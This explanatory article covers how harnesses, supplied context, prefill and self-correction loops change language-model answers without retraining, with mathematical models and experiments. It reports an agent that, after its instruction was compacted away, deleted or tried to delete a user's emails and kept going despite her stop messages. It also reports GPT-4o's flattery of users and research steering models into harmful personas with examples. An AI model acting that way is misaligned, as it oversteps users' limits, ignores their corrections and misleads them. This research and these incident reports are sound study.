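# Steering language models with supplied context and self-correction loops, without changing weights

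## Ways to change a model's answers without retraining it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to input. The weights stay fixed after training, but people who use or deploy the model can still change its answers considerably. They can place instructions, documents or examples before a question. They can also write the first words of the answer for the model to continue, ask the question again, or have the model criticise and rewrite its own draft. Usually a program called a harness does this for them. It builds the model's input, calls the model one or more times, and determines what happens to the output.

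Some of these methods improve answers and some make them worse. Researchers have disagreed most about self-correction, largely because their experiments gave the model different kinds of help.

### What a language model computes

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Apple" may be a single token, while "unbelievable" may split into "un", "believ" and "able". Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, writes the model as a function p_θ. The function takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one, and θ stands for the weights. To produce an answer, software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again on the longer sequence. It repeats this until the answer is complete. If x is the input and y₁ to yₙ are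 the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p_θ(y | x) = p_θ(y₁ | x) × p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p_θ(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model's answer is a sample from a probability distribution that depends on the input. Suppose a model is asked "Is 91 a prime number?" and gives a probability of 0.6 to "Yes" as the first token and 0.4 to "No". The correct answer is no, because 91 is 7 times 13. If someone asks the question a hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation, about sixty answers will begin with "Yes" and forty with "No", even though the weights are the same. The probabilities of all later tokens depend on the first one, so an answer that begins with "Yes" usually continues with arguments for "Yes".

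A harness changes the model's input x, or fixes the first few tokens of its output y, without changing the weights θ as retraining does. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also use activation steering, which means adding a vector to the numbers the network computes as it processes text. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats prompting and activation steering as two forms of the same kind of control.

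### What a chat model reads

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. In an older programming interface from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developers supplied a raw prompt with a marker before each human turn and each assistant turn. The current interface takes a list of messages, each with the role "user" for the question or "assistant" for the model's reply. A system prompt can precede the messages. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for this interface, describes the system prompt as a way to give the model context and instructions, such as a goal or a role.

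In its basic form, this interface is stateless. Nothing carries over between calls, so the harness resends the whole conversation with each new question. It can shorten earlier turns, add documents, or include assistant turns that the model never wrote, and the model's only input is the resulting text.

In 2026, Anthropic restricted developers' freedom to change earlier parts of a conversation. Claude models return their reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the harness sends back with the rest of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the server rejects a request if the system prompt, the tools or the messages before such a block have changed. The rule covers every account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but for several other models it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026. The company wants to stop outsiders from extracting the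 reasoning and training other models on it. Developers can still add new text at the end of the conversation. They can also edit an earlier turn by having the affected blocks dropped, but the model then continues without that part of its reasoning.

Writers differ on how much a program must do to count as a harness. De Macedo's *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives the strictest definition, which requires four things while the task is running: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that let the model perceive and alter something outside itself; active management of the model's input; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A script that only sends the prompt "Are you sure?" after each answer does not meet this definition. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) is closer to the broad sense used here, since it defines a harness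 by what it determines: what the model sees, when checks run and when the work stops. The broad sense is more useful for comparing experiments because many of the best-known studies of self-correction used little more than the kind of script that de Macedo's definition excludes.

### Four places where a harness can act

This invented conversation illustrates where a harness intervenes. The system prompt is "You are a helpful maths tutor." The user asks whether 91 is prime, and the model replies that it is, because no small number divides it.

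Before the question, the harness could have added a rule to the system prompt ("test every prime up to the square root") or a worked example showing that 87 is 3 times 29. Supplied context is any text of this kind, including instructions, documents, examples and earlier turns. Researchers call it in-context learning when examples or information in the input change a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

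The harness can also write the start of the model's answer, a technique called answer prefill. If it puts "Let me try 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn" into the assistant's turn, the model continues as if it had written those words, and the reply can no longer begin with a bare "Yes". In Anthropic's example, a multiple-choice question asks for the Greek name of the Sun, and the assistant's turn begins with "The best answer is (", so the natural next token is a letter. Anthropic's earlier guidance recommended prefill for skipping preambles, forcing a format such as JSON and keeping a role-play character consistent. Even then, prefill did not work with Claude's extended thinking mode, and some Claude models now reject any request that ends in a partly written answer.

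After the model replies, the harness can send a follow-up question, such as "Are you sure?" or the same question reworded. The model's input now includes its own "Yes" and an expression of doubt, but no new fact about 91. The new answer is sampled from a distribution that depends on both the "Yes" and the doubt.

Last, the harness can ask the model to list the errors in its reply and then rewrite the reply using that list. This is called a self-correction loop, and the harness may run it once or repeat it until the model finds no more errors. If the model points out in its critique that nobody tried 7, the rewrite will probably be right. But the critique is also sampled from the model, so it could just as well contain a false objection to a correct answer.

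The word "prefill" causes confusion in this literature because it has several meanings. Some people use it loosely for anything that comes before the question, which is supplied context. Anthropic uses it for text in the model's own turn. Engineers who run models on servers use it for the stage in which the hardware processes the whole input before generating the first new token. That stage affects speed and cost but is unrelated to the methods described here.

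### Where the feedback comes from

The model critiqued its answer about 91 without new evidence from tools, tests, people or other models, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. If the harness instead runs a short program that divides 91 by 7 and adds the result to the conversation, the model has external feedback. The two procedures can use almost identical prompts, so a report that "the model corrected itself" means little unless the reader knows which one the experimenters ran.

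*Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), a guide for programmers on martinfowler.com, makes a similar distinction between "guides", which steer a coding agent before it acts, and "sensors", which examine the result afterwards. An agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop with tools. Some sensors are computational, such as tests and type checkers, and give reliable results. Others are "inferential", which means they use a language model as the judge, and their verdicts can vary from run to run. A test suite is clearly external feedback, but a language model's review is harder to classify, especially if the reviewer has the same weights as the model that wrote the code.

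Rethlas, a proof-writing system that Liu describes, falls between self-correction and external feedback. One agent writes a proof and another referees it. The referee starts with a fresh context that contains the proof and its references but not the reasoning that led to them. Liu justifies the split by arguing that models, like human authors, tend to believe their own proofs, and that self-checking reduces errors only mildly. This is a practitioner's judgement, and Liu gives no error rate. If both agents run on the same model, the referee's advantage must come from its different input and whatever it looks up. As an example of external feedback, the programmer Hashimoto (2026) reports in *My AI Adoption Journey* that an agent with a way to verify its work fixes its own mistakes "more often than not". This is also one person's experience, but the agent has real evidence to check its work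 against.

### Base models, assistants and reasoning models

The effect of a prompt also depends on how the developer trained the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual sequence. The company starts with a base model, trained only to predict text, and fine-tunes it on good responses written by people or other models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The result is an assistant model, which will answer the question about 91. A base model might instead continue with a list of further quiz questions, since such lists are common in its training text.

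A reasoning model has had further training, usually reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. That chain may already contain the checking that a harness would otherwise request, so a finding about how a 2023 assistant responds to "Are you sure?" may not hold for a 2026 reasoning model. The distinction between assistants and reasoning models is also becoming less clear. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers could switch off reasoning in Claude Opus 5 at most effort settings, but in Claude Opus 5.5 they can only turn it down.

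The harness can also influence a model's weights. Gabriel Chua of OpenAI explains on programmer Simon Willison's blog that the company trains its Codex models, which write software, with the Codex harness present. When such a model does well in that harness, it is partly because of this training.

### A short history

In 2020 Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could take on a new task from a few examples in its input, a technique that became known as few-shot prompting. This made prompting a serious alternative to retraining for many small tasks. In 2022 Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a model criticise and rewrite its answers according to written principles, and then trained a model on the rewrites. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, also had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers, but involved no training.

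Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to train models to do more of the checking themselves. The software around the models also grew, and in early 2026 the work of designing it got a name, "harness engineering". On 4 February, *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) used "harness" for the loop and logic that all versions of OpenAI's coding agent share. A day later, Hashimoto proposed "harness engineering" for the habit of changing an agent's environment after each mistake so that it cannot recur. Within a week, *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) described an OpenAI product of about a million lines, all written by agents, including the tests and documentation. The engineers specified what they wanted and designed the agents' environment and feedback loops. The word "harness" is much older, and De Macedo traces it from horse tack to the test harnesses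 of ordinary software and the evaluation suites of machine learning. Agents now also help write and improve harnesses.

### Use in oversight

People responsible for a model's behaviour have practical reasons to care about these methods, including cost. Liu observes that a harness is cheaper and faster to revise than a model, and that most research groups cannot afford to train a model with frontier mathematical ability. Hashimoto keeps a file of instructions for the agents that work on his software and adds a line whenever one of them behaves badly. He reports that this almost completely fixed the faults he added lines for.

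Text is also quick to change and to change back. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had seen the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which by its account quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours even though that model needed no training.

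Anyone who has a copy of a system prompt can also read it. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared the versions from before and after the fix and found that the earlier one had told the model to adapt to the user over the course of the conversation. He had to rely on a leaked copy, since prompts are not always public. OpenAI later blamed the flattery mainly on changes to training, which nobody could have learned about from the prompt. Together, these changes, which included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that held flattery in check.

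The main weakness of supplied text is that it works only while it is in the model's input. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to her account, quoted by Willison, she asked it to suggest what to delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked in a small test inbox, for weeks according to Goldman (2026) in Fortune. Her real inbox was much larger, and the conversation outgrew what the model could take in at once. The harness then compacted the conversation, replacing the older part with a summary that left out her instruction. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it tried to delete emails. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer.

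A rule in the harness's code would have survived the compaction. If the program had refused every deletion until Yue pressed a button, the loss of one sentence from the model's input would have done her no harm. De Macedo's fourth condition covers this kind of case. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* treats all the software around the model as a matter for policy as well as engineering.

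## What mathematical models predict about context and revision

A language model's answer depends on its whole input, but we can't predict from that alone how far ten examples will shift the answer, or whether a second attempt will be better than the first. Researchers have built mathematical models of both effects that are simple enough to work through by hand and make predictions that experiments can test.

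### Examples as evidence

Suppose a harness places N questions before the real one, each already answered the way a certain character would answer it. Bigelow and colleagues treat the next answer as a choice between two hypotheses: c, that answers should match this character, and c′, that they should not. By Bayes' rule, the odds on c after the examples equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better c explains the examples than c′ does. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

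log odds after the examples = log odds before + log likelihood ratio

The log odds before any examples are a constant, b, which is negative for behaviour the model rarely shows unprompted. If every example carried the same weight, the likelihood term would grow in proportion to N. Earlier experiments with long prompts suggested that each further example adds less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the nth example contribute A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. The sum of N such contributions is roughly γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α), and so

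log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts log odds into a probability. Log odds of zero correspond to a probability of one half. (One equation in the paper has minus signs inside the sigmoid, which would make examples suppress the behaviour they demonstrate. The form given here follows the paper's own definition of the log odds.)

Suppose, with invented values, that b = −4, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, so that the evidence grows with the square root of N. With no examples, the probability of the behaviour is 0.02. With 9 examples, the log odds are −4 + 0.8 × 3 = −1.6 and the probability is 0.17. It reaches 0.50 at 25 examples and 0.92 at 64. The first few examples seem to have little effect, but the behaviour eventually becomes very likely, even though each new example adds less evidence than the last.

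The probability passes one half at the crossover point, N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), which is 25 examples here. If training had made the behaviour rarer, with b = −6, the crossover would come at about 56 examples. Activation steering with a vector of strength m adds a × m to the log odds, whatever the examples are. If that amount is 1.6, the crossover falls from 25 examples to 9, so two mild interventions can together produce a change that neither would produce alone.

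Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta, using five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds of moral nihilism. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The answer that fit the persona was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so the model could not match the persona by always agreeing. The researchers gave the model up to 128 examples, formatted as earlier turns of a chat.

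The researchers fitted the formula to results at some steering strengths and used it to predict results at the strengths they had left out. Predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98, averaged over the five sets, and predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97. Overall correlations were 0.98 and 0.97 for similar-sized models from Alibaba and Google, and 0.98 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, though it adopted the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model already shows, such as an interest in science.

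The fits are close, but the researchers held out steering strengths, not context lengths, so the results give less reason to trust an extrapolation from 20 examples to 200. The formula has four adjustable parameters and describes averages over many prompts, not any single conversation. It also does not hold under very strong steering, where answers drifted towards chance however many examples the input contained.

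A good fit also does not establish what the network does internally. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, contain "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. This copying might produce the same curve without anything resembling a belief about hypotheses. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations against each other. They gave the base version of Llama-3.1-8B long lists of nouns in which each word was a neighbour of the previous one on a hidden map. One map was a four-by-four grid, and the other was a ring of 16 words.

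The researchers reasoned that a model that infers the map should need more evidence for the more complicated one, while a model that copies should treat both alike. Their fitted curves did show a stronger initial bias against the grid, the more complicated map. But the grid has 24 links and the ring has 16, so each grid link appears less often, and copying could also produce this bias. When the researchers mixed the two walks in equal parts, the model's activations represented both maps in separate directions, which is harder to explain by copying alone.

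Kowalyshyn and colleagues also transplanted activations from a run on one map into a run on the other. In the late layers, this almost completely switched the model's preference, even for links that had never appeared in the second text. But a transplant so close to the output would probably carry over any prediction, however the model had arrived at it. A score that should fall as the activations come to mirror the map instead rose from 0.785 to 0.828. They conclude that inference and copying operate side by side. For predicting behaviour alone, the Bayesian formula may be useful under either account.

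### What one round of revision does to accuracy

In a self-correction loop, the earlier answer in the model's input is its own, and it may be right or wrong. Two rates describe what a round of revision does to a set of questions. The recovery rate, r, is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right. The harm rate, h, is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. If accuracy before the round is A, then

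change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r − A × h

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) states the equation in these terms. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives it under other names and stresses that it is an accounting identity, so it holds for any set of before-and-after results, whatever the model did.

Revision can raise one model's accuracy and lower another's, even when both have the same recovery and harm rates, because the effect also depends on initial accuracy. For example, two models might each answer 100 questions and then revise with a recovery rate of 0.15 and a harm rate of 0.10. If the first starts with 80 right answers, it corrects 3 of its 20 wrong ones and spoils 8 of its right ones, so its accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75. If the second starts with 40 right answers, it corrects 9 of its 60 wrong ones and spoils 4 of its right ones, so its accuracy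 rises from 0.40 to 0.45.

The equation can be rearranged to show where the balance tips:

change in accuracy = (r + h) × (S − A), where S = r / (r + h)

A round therefore raises accuracy exactly when A is below S. In the example S is 0.15/0.25, or 0.60. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, call this value the stationary accuracy, because repeated rounds settle there if the rates stay constant. The mathematics is that of a two-state Markov chain, a process that jumps between two conditions (here "right" and "wrong") with fixed probabilities. After t rounds, accuracy is

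Aₜ = S + (1 − r − h)ᵗ × (A₀ − S)

With the rates above, each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap:

| Rounds of revision | Starting at 0.80 | Starting at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

After ten rounds, two models that began 40 points apart in accuracy are about two points apart. In the long run, accuracy depends only on the two rates.

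The more accurate a model already is, the larger the share of its wrong answers that revision must fix to offset a given harm rate. For accuracy to stay the same, the recovery rate must equal the harm rate multiplied by A/(1 − A), which Reitich calculates to be 3 at an accuracy of 0.75 and 19 at 0.95. At 0.95, a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5%, lowers accuracy even if revision fixes every wrong answer. A developer who adds a review step to a model that is usually right therefore needs above all to keep the harm rate low.

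Some experiments use an oracle label, the known correct answer, to stop the model from revising answers that are already right. The harm rate is then zero and S is 1, so any recovery rate above zero will eventually push accuracy towards 100%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive this result and confirm it by experiment in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. A harness in ordinary use has no answer key, so the model can still change right answers to wrong ones.

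Published totals often don't show how often revision corrects wrong answers or how often it spoils right ones. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after revising. Reitich shows that the model could have corrected anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers, while spoiling between 8 and 17 right ones. Finding the actual numbers requires a record of each question before and after revision.

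### When the rates change from round to round

The one-round equation is always true, but the forecast for many rounds assumes that r and h stay constant. Yang and colleagues have a good reason to expect this for a single question. Their procedure shows the model only its latest answer, so the input doesn't indicate whether it is the second round or the sixth. The argument also requires every wrong answer to a question to be equally easy to repair, but a slip in the last line and a misreading of the question may not be.

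Applying the chain to a whole dataset also assumes constant rates. Yang and colleagues tested this assumption with eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, on eight datasets. Their forecasts, based on rates measured in a single round of revision, closely tracked accuracy over five rounds. Artificially changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy, as the chain predicts.

The forecast can still fail when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Of its 40 mistakes, 20 are slips, each with a 0.30 chance of repair in any round, and 20 come from facts the model does not know, which no round repairs. The first round fixes 6 of the 40, so the measured recovery rate is 0.15, and the chain predicts that accuracy will climb towards 1. But accuracy cannot pass 0.80, because as the slips are repaired,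 a growing share of the remaining mistakes are ones the model cannot fix. The forecast is too high by only one percentage point after two rounds (0.71 against 0.70), but by 13 points after ten. A close match over a few rounds is therefore weak evidence about where accuracy will end up.

Reitich found an effect of this kind in a sequence of two operations. Mistral, an open-weight model, first re-solved arithmetic problems and pairs of linear equations using another model's worked solution. A third model then checked the result and sometimes replaced it. Forecasts that used the same pair of rates per operation for both types of problem missed the final accuracy on linear equations by 12 percentage points. Using separate rates for each type reduced the error to less than 2 points.

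The rates also differ between models, which may add to the disadvantage of accurate models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as setting up a problem wrongly, that are harder for them to correct. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of errors by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but only 22% of errors by the stronger DeepSeek model. If this pattern holds generally, an accurate model has fewer wrong answers to correct and less chance of correcting each one.

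An inaccurate model, by contrast, can improve without any reasoning. A model that picks at random among four options in each round of revision has a recovery rate of 0.25, a harm rate of 0.75, and a stationary accuracy of 0.25. If its first answers were right only 10% of the time because the questions had tempting wrong options, revision would raise its accuracy to 25%. He et al. suspect that random switching explains the rise of about two points they saw on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which their model began at about 10%.

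Because questions differ in difficulty, the chain can be applied to each one separately. *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains small networks on past runs to predict a new question's two rates of change and the chance that the first answer is right. Its harness skips revision when that chance is at or above the question's stationary accuracy plus a margin for error. The method depends on accurate predictions, since a harness that misjudges which first answers are right will choose the wrong ones to revise.

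### How a network could use a criticised answer

The two-state chain takes the recovery rate as given. *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines how a network with fixed weights could use a criticised answer. The paper describes a self-correction loop as a list of triplets, each containing a query, a response and a reward, which is the critic's score for the response. Developers use similar data to train assistants on human preferences. The paper proves that a transformer can carry out a comparable learning step while it reads its input, which it calls in-context alignment.

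The setting is far simpler than language. The query is a list of numbers, x, and the right response is W\*x, where W\* is an unknown table of numbers that defines a linear rule. The reward is higher the closer a response is to W\*x. Ordinary few-shot prompts give the network correct responses to imitate, but here the context contains only attempts, most of them wrong, and their scores.

With two attempts, the mathematics is short. Call the better-scored attempt y₁, the other y₂, and the network's current guess ŷ. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for preferences, turns distances into a probability that y₁ is the better attempt:

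P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(−|ŷ − y₁|²) / [exp(−|ŷ − y₁|²) + exp(−|ŷ − y₂|²)]

Since the critic has ranked y₁ higher, the network should change its guess so that this probability rises. One step of gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, changes the guess by

2η × β₂ × (y₁ − y₂)

Here η sets the step size, and β₂ is the probability the formula currently gives the opposite ranking. The guess moves in the direction from the worse attempt to the better one, and it moves further when the formula had ranked the worse one higher.

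Wang and colleagues prove that two attention heads can perform this step together. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that gather information from elsewhere in the input. One head picks out the attempt with the highest reward, and the other computes a weighted average of both attempts. To rank N attempts, the construction needs N − 1 stacked transformer blocks, which may be one reason depth helps.

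An inaccurate critic can make the guess worse. Suppose the right response is 2, the attempts are 3 and 5, and the current guess is 4. If the critic correctly scores 3 above 5, a step with η = 0.5 moves the guess to 3, and the error shrinks from 2 to 1. If the critic swaps the scores, the same step moves the guess to 5, and the error grows to 3. The network performs the same calculation in both cases and cannot detect that the scores are wrong. The proof applies equally to rewards from people, test programs or the model itself, so it does not show that a model's criticism of its own work will be good enough.

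The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training on ordinary text produces them. Wang and colleagues found partial evidence that training can produce such weights when they trained a 20-layer transformer on artificial problems of this type. Its predictions improved as it saw more scored attempts, and with enough attempts it slightly outperformed explicit gradient descent. Its errors grew when the researchers replaced some of the rewards with random numbers.

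They then looked for the same dependence in real assistants, using a benchmark of questions that can elicit social stereotypes. Two open-weight assistants, Vicuna-7b and Llama2-7b-chat, answered each question, reviewed the answer for bias and answered again. The second answers were better in most of the nine categories, which included gender, religion and disability. On Vicuna, the categories with the largest gains tended to be those in which the model judged its own answers most accurately. A correlation over nine categories is weak evidence, but the researchers also varied the accuracy of the verdicts directly. Performance fell as they corrupted a growing share of correct verdicts. Revision helped for up to three rounds with correct verdicts, but performance began to deteriorate after about one round when the model used its own.

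A model with 1.8 billion parameters failed to improve even when the researchers supplied correct verdicts, so a network needs the ability to use feedback in addition to an accurate critic.

### Whether rereading can add information

Wang and colleagues chose bias because they expected models to recognise a harmful answer easily. A more general argument holds that a model should gain nothing by judging its own work. When it rereads an answer, it has the question, the answer and its weights, all of which it had before. Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, expresses the argument as a bound from information theory:

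I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

G is the answer, T is whether it is right, S is the checker's verdict, and Z is the set of blind spots that the writer and checker share. The quantity I(T; S | G) measures how much someone who already has the answer can learn about its correctness from the verdict. The bound limits this to what they could learn from knowing the blind spots. The same limit applies to any number of verdicts combined.

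Suppose a checker approves 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. One approval multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1.5, and ten independent approvals multiply them by about 58. But if the checker overlooks the same flaw every time, ten approvals provide no more evidence than one, and a harness that counts them separately will assign a very high probability to a wrong answer. *DIANOIA* (2026) concludes that designers should prefer program execution to written criticism where they can. It proves that a verdict with any error rate leaves some uncertainty about correctness, whereas a complete and deterministic test leaves none.

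The argument's weak point is that information theory does not account for the computation needed to reach an answer. The number 91 already determines that 91 is not prime, so in the strict sense even a calculator adds no information, yet someone who has not done the division learns something from doing it. Similarly, a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token and can use a second pass to work out what it skipped in the first. Brilliant's proof rules this out by assuming that, once the answer and the blind spots are known, the verdict has no further connection with correctness. A checker that works through the problem again violates that assumption. Brilliant presents the bound as conditional, and suggests that even the same model may judge more independently in a fresh context that omits the original reasoning.

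Extra computation should help most where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Finding a factor of 8,633 by trying the primes in order takes 24 attempts, ending at 89, while checking that 8,633 = 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. A model that proposes a wrong factorisation therefore has a good chance of catching the mistake on review. The advantage also depends on the answer given, because a reviewer checking the claim that 8,633 is prime would have to repeat the whole search.

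Experiments offer some support. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one round of self-criticism raised the answer accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini by 2–5%, but on only 40 problems, that is one or two more correct answers. Computation also cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use written feedback, notes that a model's internal feedback cannot identify information missing from its knowledge. For example, a model asked who won a village election last week would need to look up the result, however long it reasoned.

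Even when a network holds useful information about its own mistakes, its written criticism may not use it. The philosopher Eno Agolli makes this distinction in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026). The process that leads a system to keep or drop a conclusion may respond to signs of sound reasoning that its self-assessment cannot use. A harness that discards every answer the self-assessment rejects could then make the system worse, even if the assessment is usually right.

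A numerical example illustrates Agolli's point about reliability. Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time, and its self-assessment is right 90% of the time for right and wrong answers alike. Out of 1,000 answers, the assessment will reject 45 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones, so about two thirds of its rejections are mistaken. The assessment changes the outcome only when it disagrees with the answer, and general reliability is a poor guide to those cases. Agolli concludes that a negative assessment should prompt further checking but not automatically overrule the answer.

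### From small models to deployed systems

None of these mathematical models can establish how a large deployed system will behave, mainly because their parameters depend on the whole procedure, not just the language model. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When the same request also included a helper text written by Mistral, it broke 100. In another test, a model chose among four answers, including the original. It kept the original 79% of the time when that answer was listed first, but only 28% of the time after Reitich shuffled the order.

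A harness for long tasks keeps changing its model's input as it adds tool results and compacts the conversation. A recovery rate measured at the first step may not apply at the fiftieth, so the two-state chain cannot forecast the outcome without new measurements. The Bayesian formula is similarly limited because it describes examples that all point the same way, whereas a real conversation may contain a system prompt, a user's request and a retrieved document that conflict.

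Yang and colleagues and He and colleagues fitted the two-state chain to results from ordinary assistants on tasks scored simply as right or wrong. Errors that survive a reasoning model's own checking may be harder to repair. Much deployed work also can't be classed simply as right or wrong. A single revision can add a missing argument to a report and remove an accurate figure, and the two-state chain cannot represent both changes.

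The one-round identity is still useful in deployment if someone can judge the results. Reitich recommends that developers record whether the output succeeded before and after each step. This is easy for code with a test suite. For an assistant that gives legal or medical advice, the operator would have to pay experts to check a sample of first and revised answers to tell whether the revision step was helping.

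## Experiments that vary what comes before the question

Researchers can measure the effect of supplied context by keeping the model and the question the same and changing only the text that comes first. They sample many answers with each version and compare them. Some of these experiments test how much assistant training a prompt can replace, and others test whether an agent obeys an instruction not to cheat or do harm.

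### How far a prompt can replace assistant training

Assistant training makes a base model answer questions reliably. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the model has already learned nearly all its knowledge and skills from raw text, and assistant training mainly teaches it a style to use with people. If so, a good prompt should have much of the same effect.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first compared an assistant with its base model token by token. They had Meta's assistant Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 questions. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the assistant had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The two models' choices differed mostly on words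 of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and mostly near the start of an answer.

These percentages overstate how similar the models are in use. The base model was always continuing the assistant's text, so it never had to produce a good opening itself. A single token can also determine the whole answer, as "sorry" does when it begins a refusal.

The researchers then wrote a prompt for base models, called URIAL, containing general rules for an assistant and three example questions and answers. The example answers respond warmly to the question, use numbered points where these fit and end with a short summary. OpenAI models rated the responses to 1,000 test instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. Llama-2-70b averaged 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's trained assistant. The smaller Llama-2-7b averaged 4.33 with URIAL, just below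 the 4.47 of its assistant version. With ordinary examples in a plain style, it scored only 3.18.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) later found a larger gap using MT-Bench, a test scored from 1 to 10 in which every question has a follow-up. URIAL again came close to assistant training for Llama-2-70B (7.11 against 7.20), but not for stronger models. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with URIAL, while the GPT-4 assistant scored 8.99. The difference was one point on opening questions (7.96 against 8.96) and about four points on follow-ups (5.04 against 9.03).

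Zhao and colleagues suspected the cause was that URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. When they added two-turn examples, Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-up questions rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below its assistant version. They also found that the examples helped less than had been thought. When the software was set to pick the most probable token and penalise repetition, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 6.52 on opening questions without any examples, and URIAL raised this only to 6.99.

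Examples with mismatched answers can be worse than no examples. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 on opening questions with no examples and 7.81 with six well-chosen ones. When the researchers shifted the answers along by one, so that each question was followed by the answer to another, the score fell to 2.13.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) asked whether an assistant's base model could already have given the same answers. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answer each of 484 open-ended questions five times, before and after assistant training. The assistant's answers resembled one another more, which earlier studies had treated as a loss of diversity. But the assistant's answers were also much longer, averaging 412 words against 37 on controversial questions, and more often presented both sides. When a base-model answer contained something the assistant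 had left out, that base-model answer was usually unhelpful.

The researchers next tried to make the base model reproduce the assistant's answers. They measured similarity as the proportion of word stems that two answers share. The most successful prompt included GPT-4's summary of the assistant's answer to the question. On 50 varied questions, the closest of five base-model answers had a similarity of 0.33 to the assistant's, while the assistant's answers had an average similarity of 0.34 to one another. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

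Lake and colleagues conclude that assistant training captures a useful part of the base model's range without extending it. Their evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a base model can write such an answer when given a summary of roughly what to say, because the summary supplied much of the content. The experiment also compared the best of five attempts with an average, and used only models of up to 7 billion parameters.

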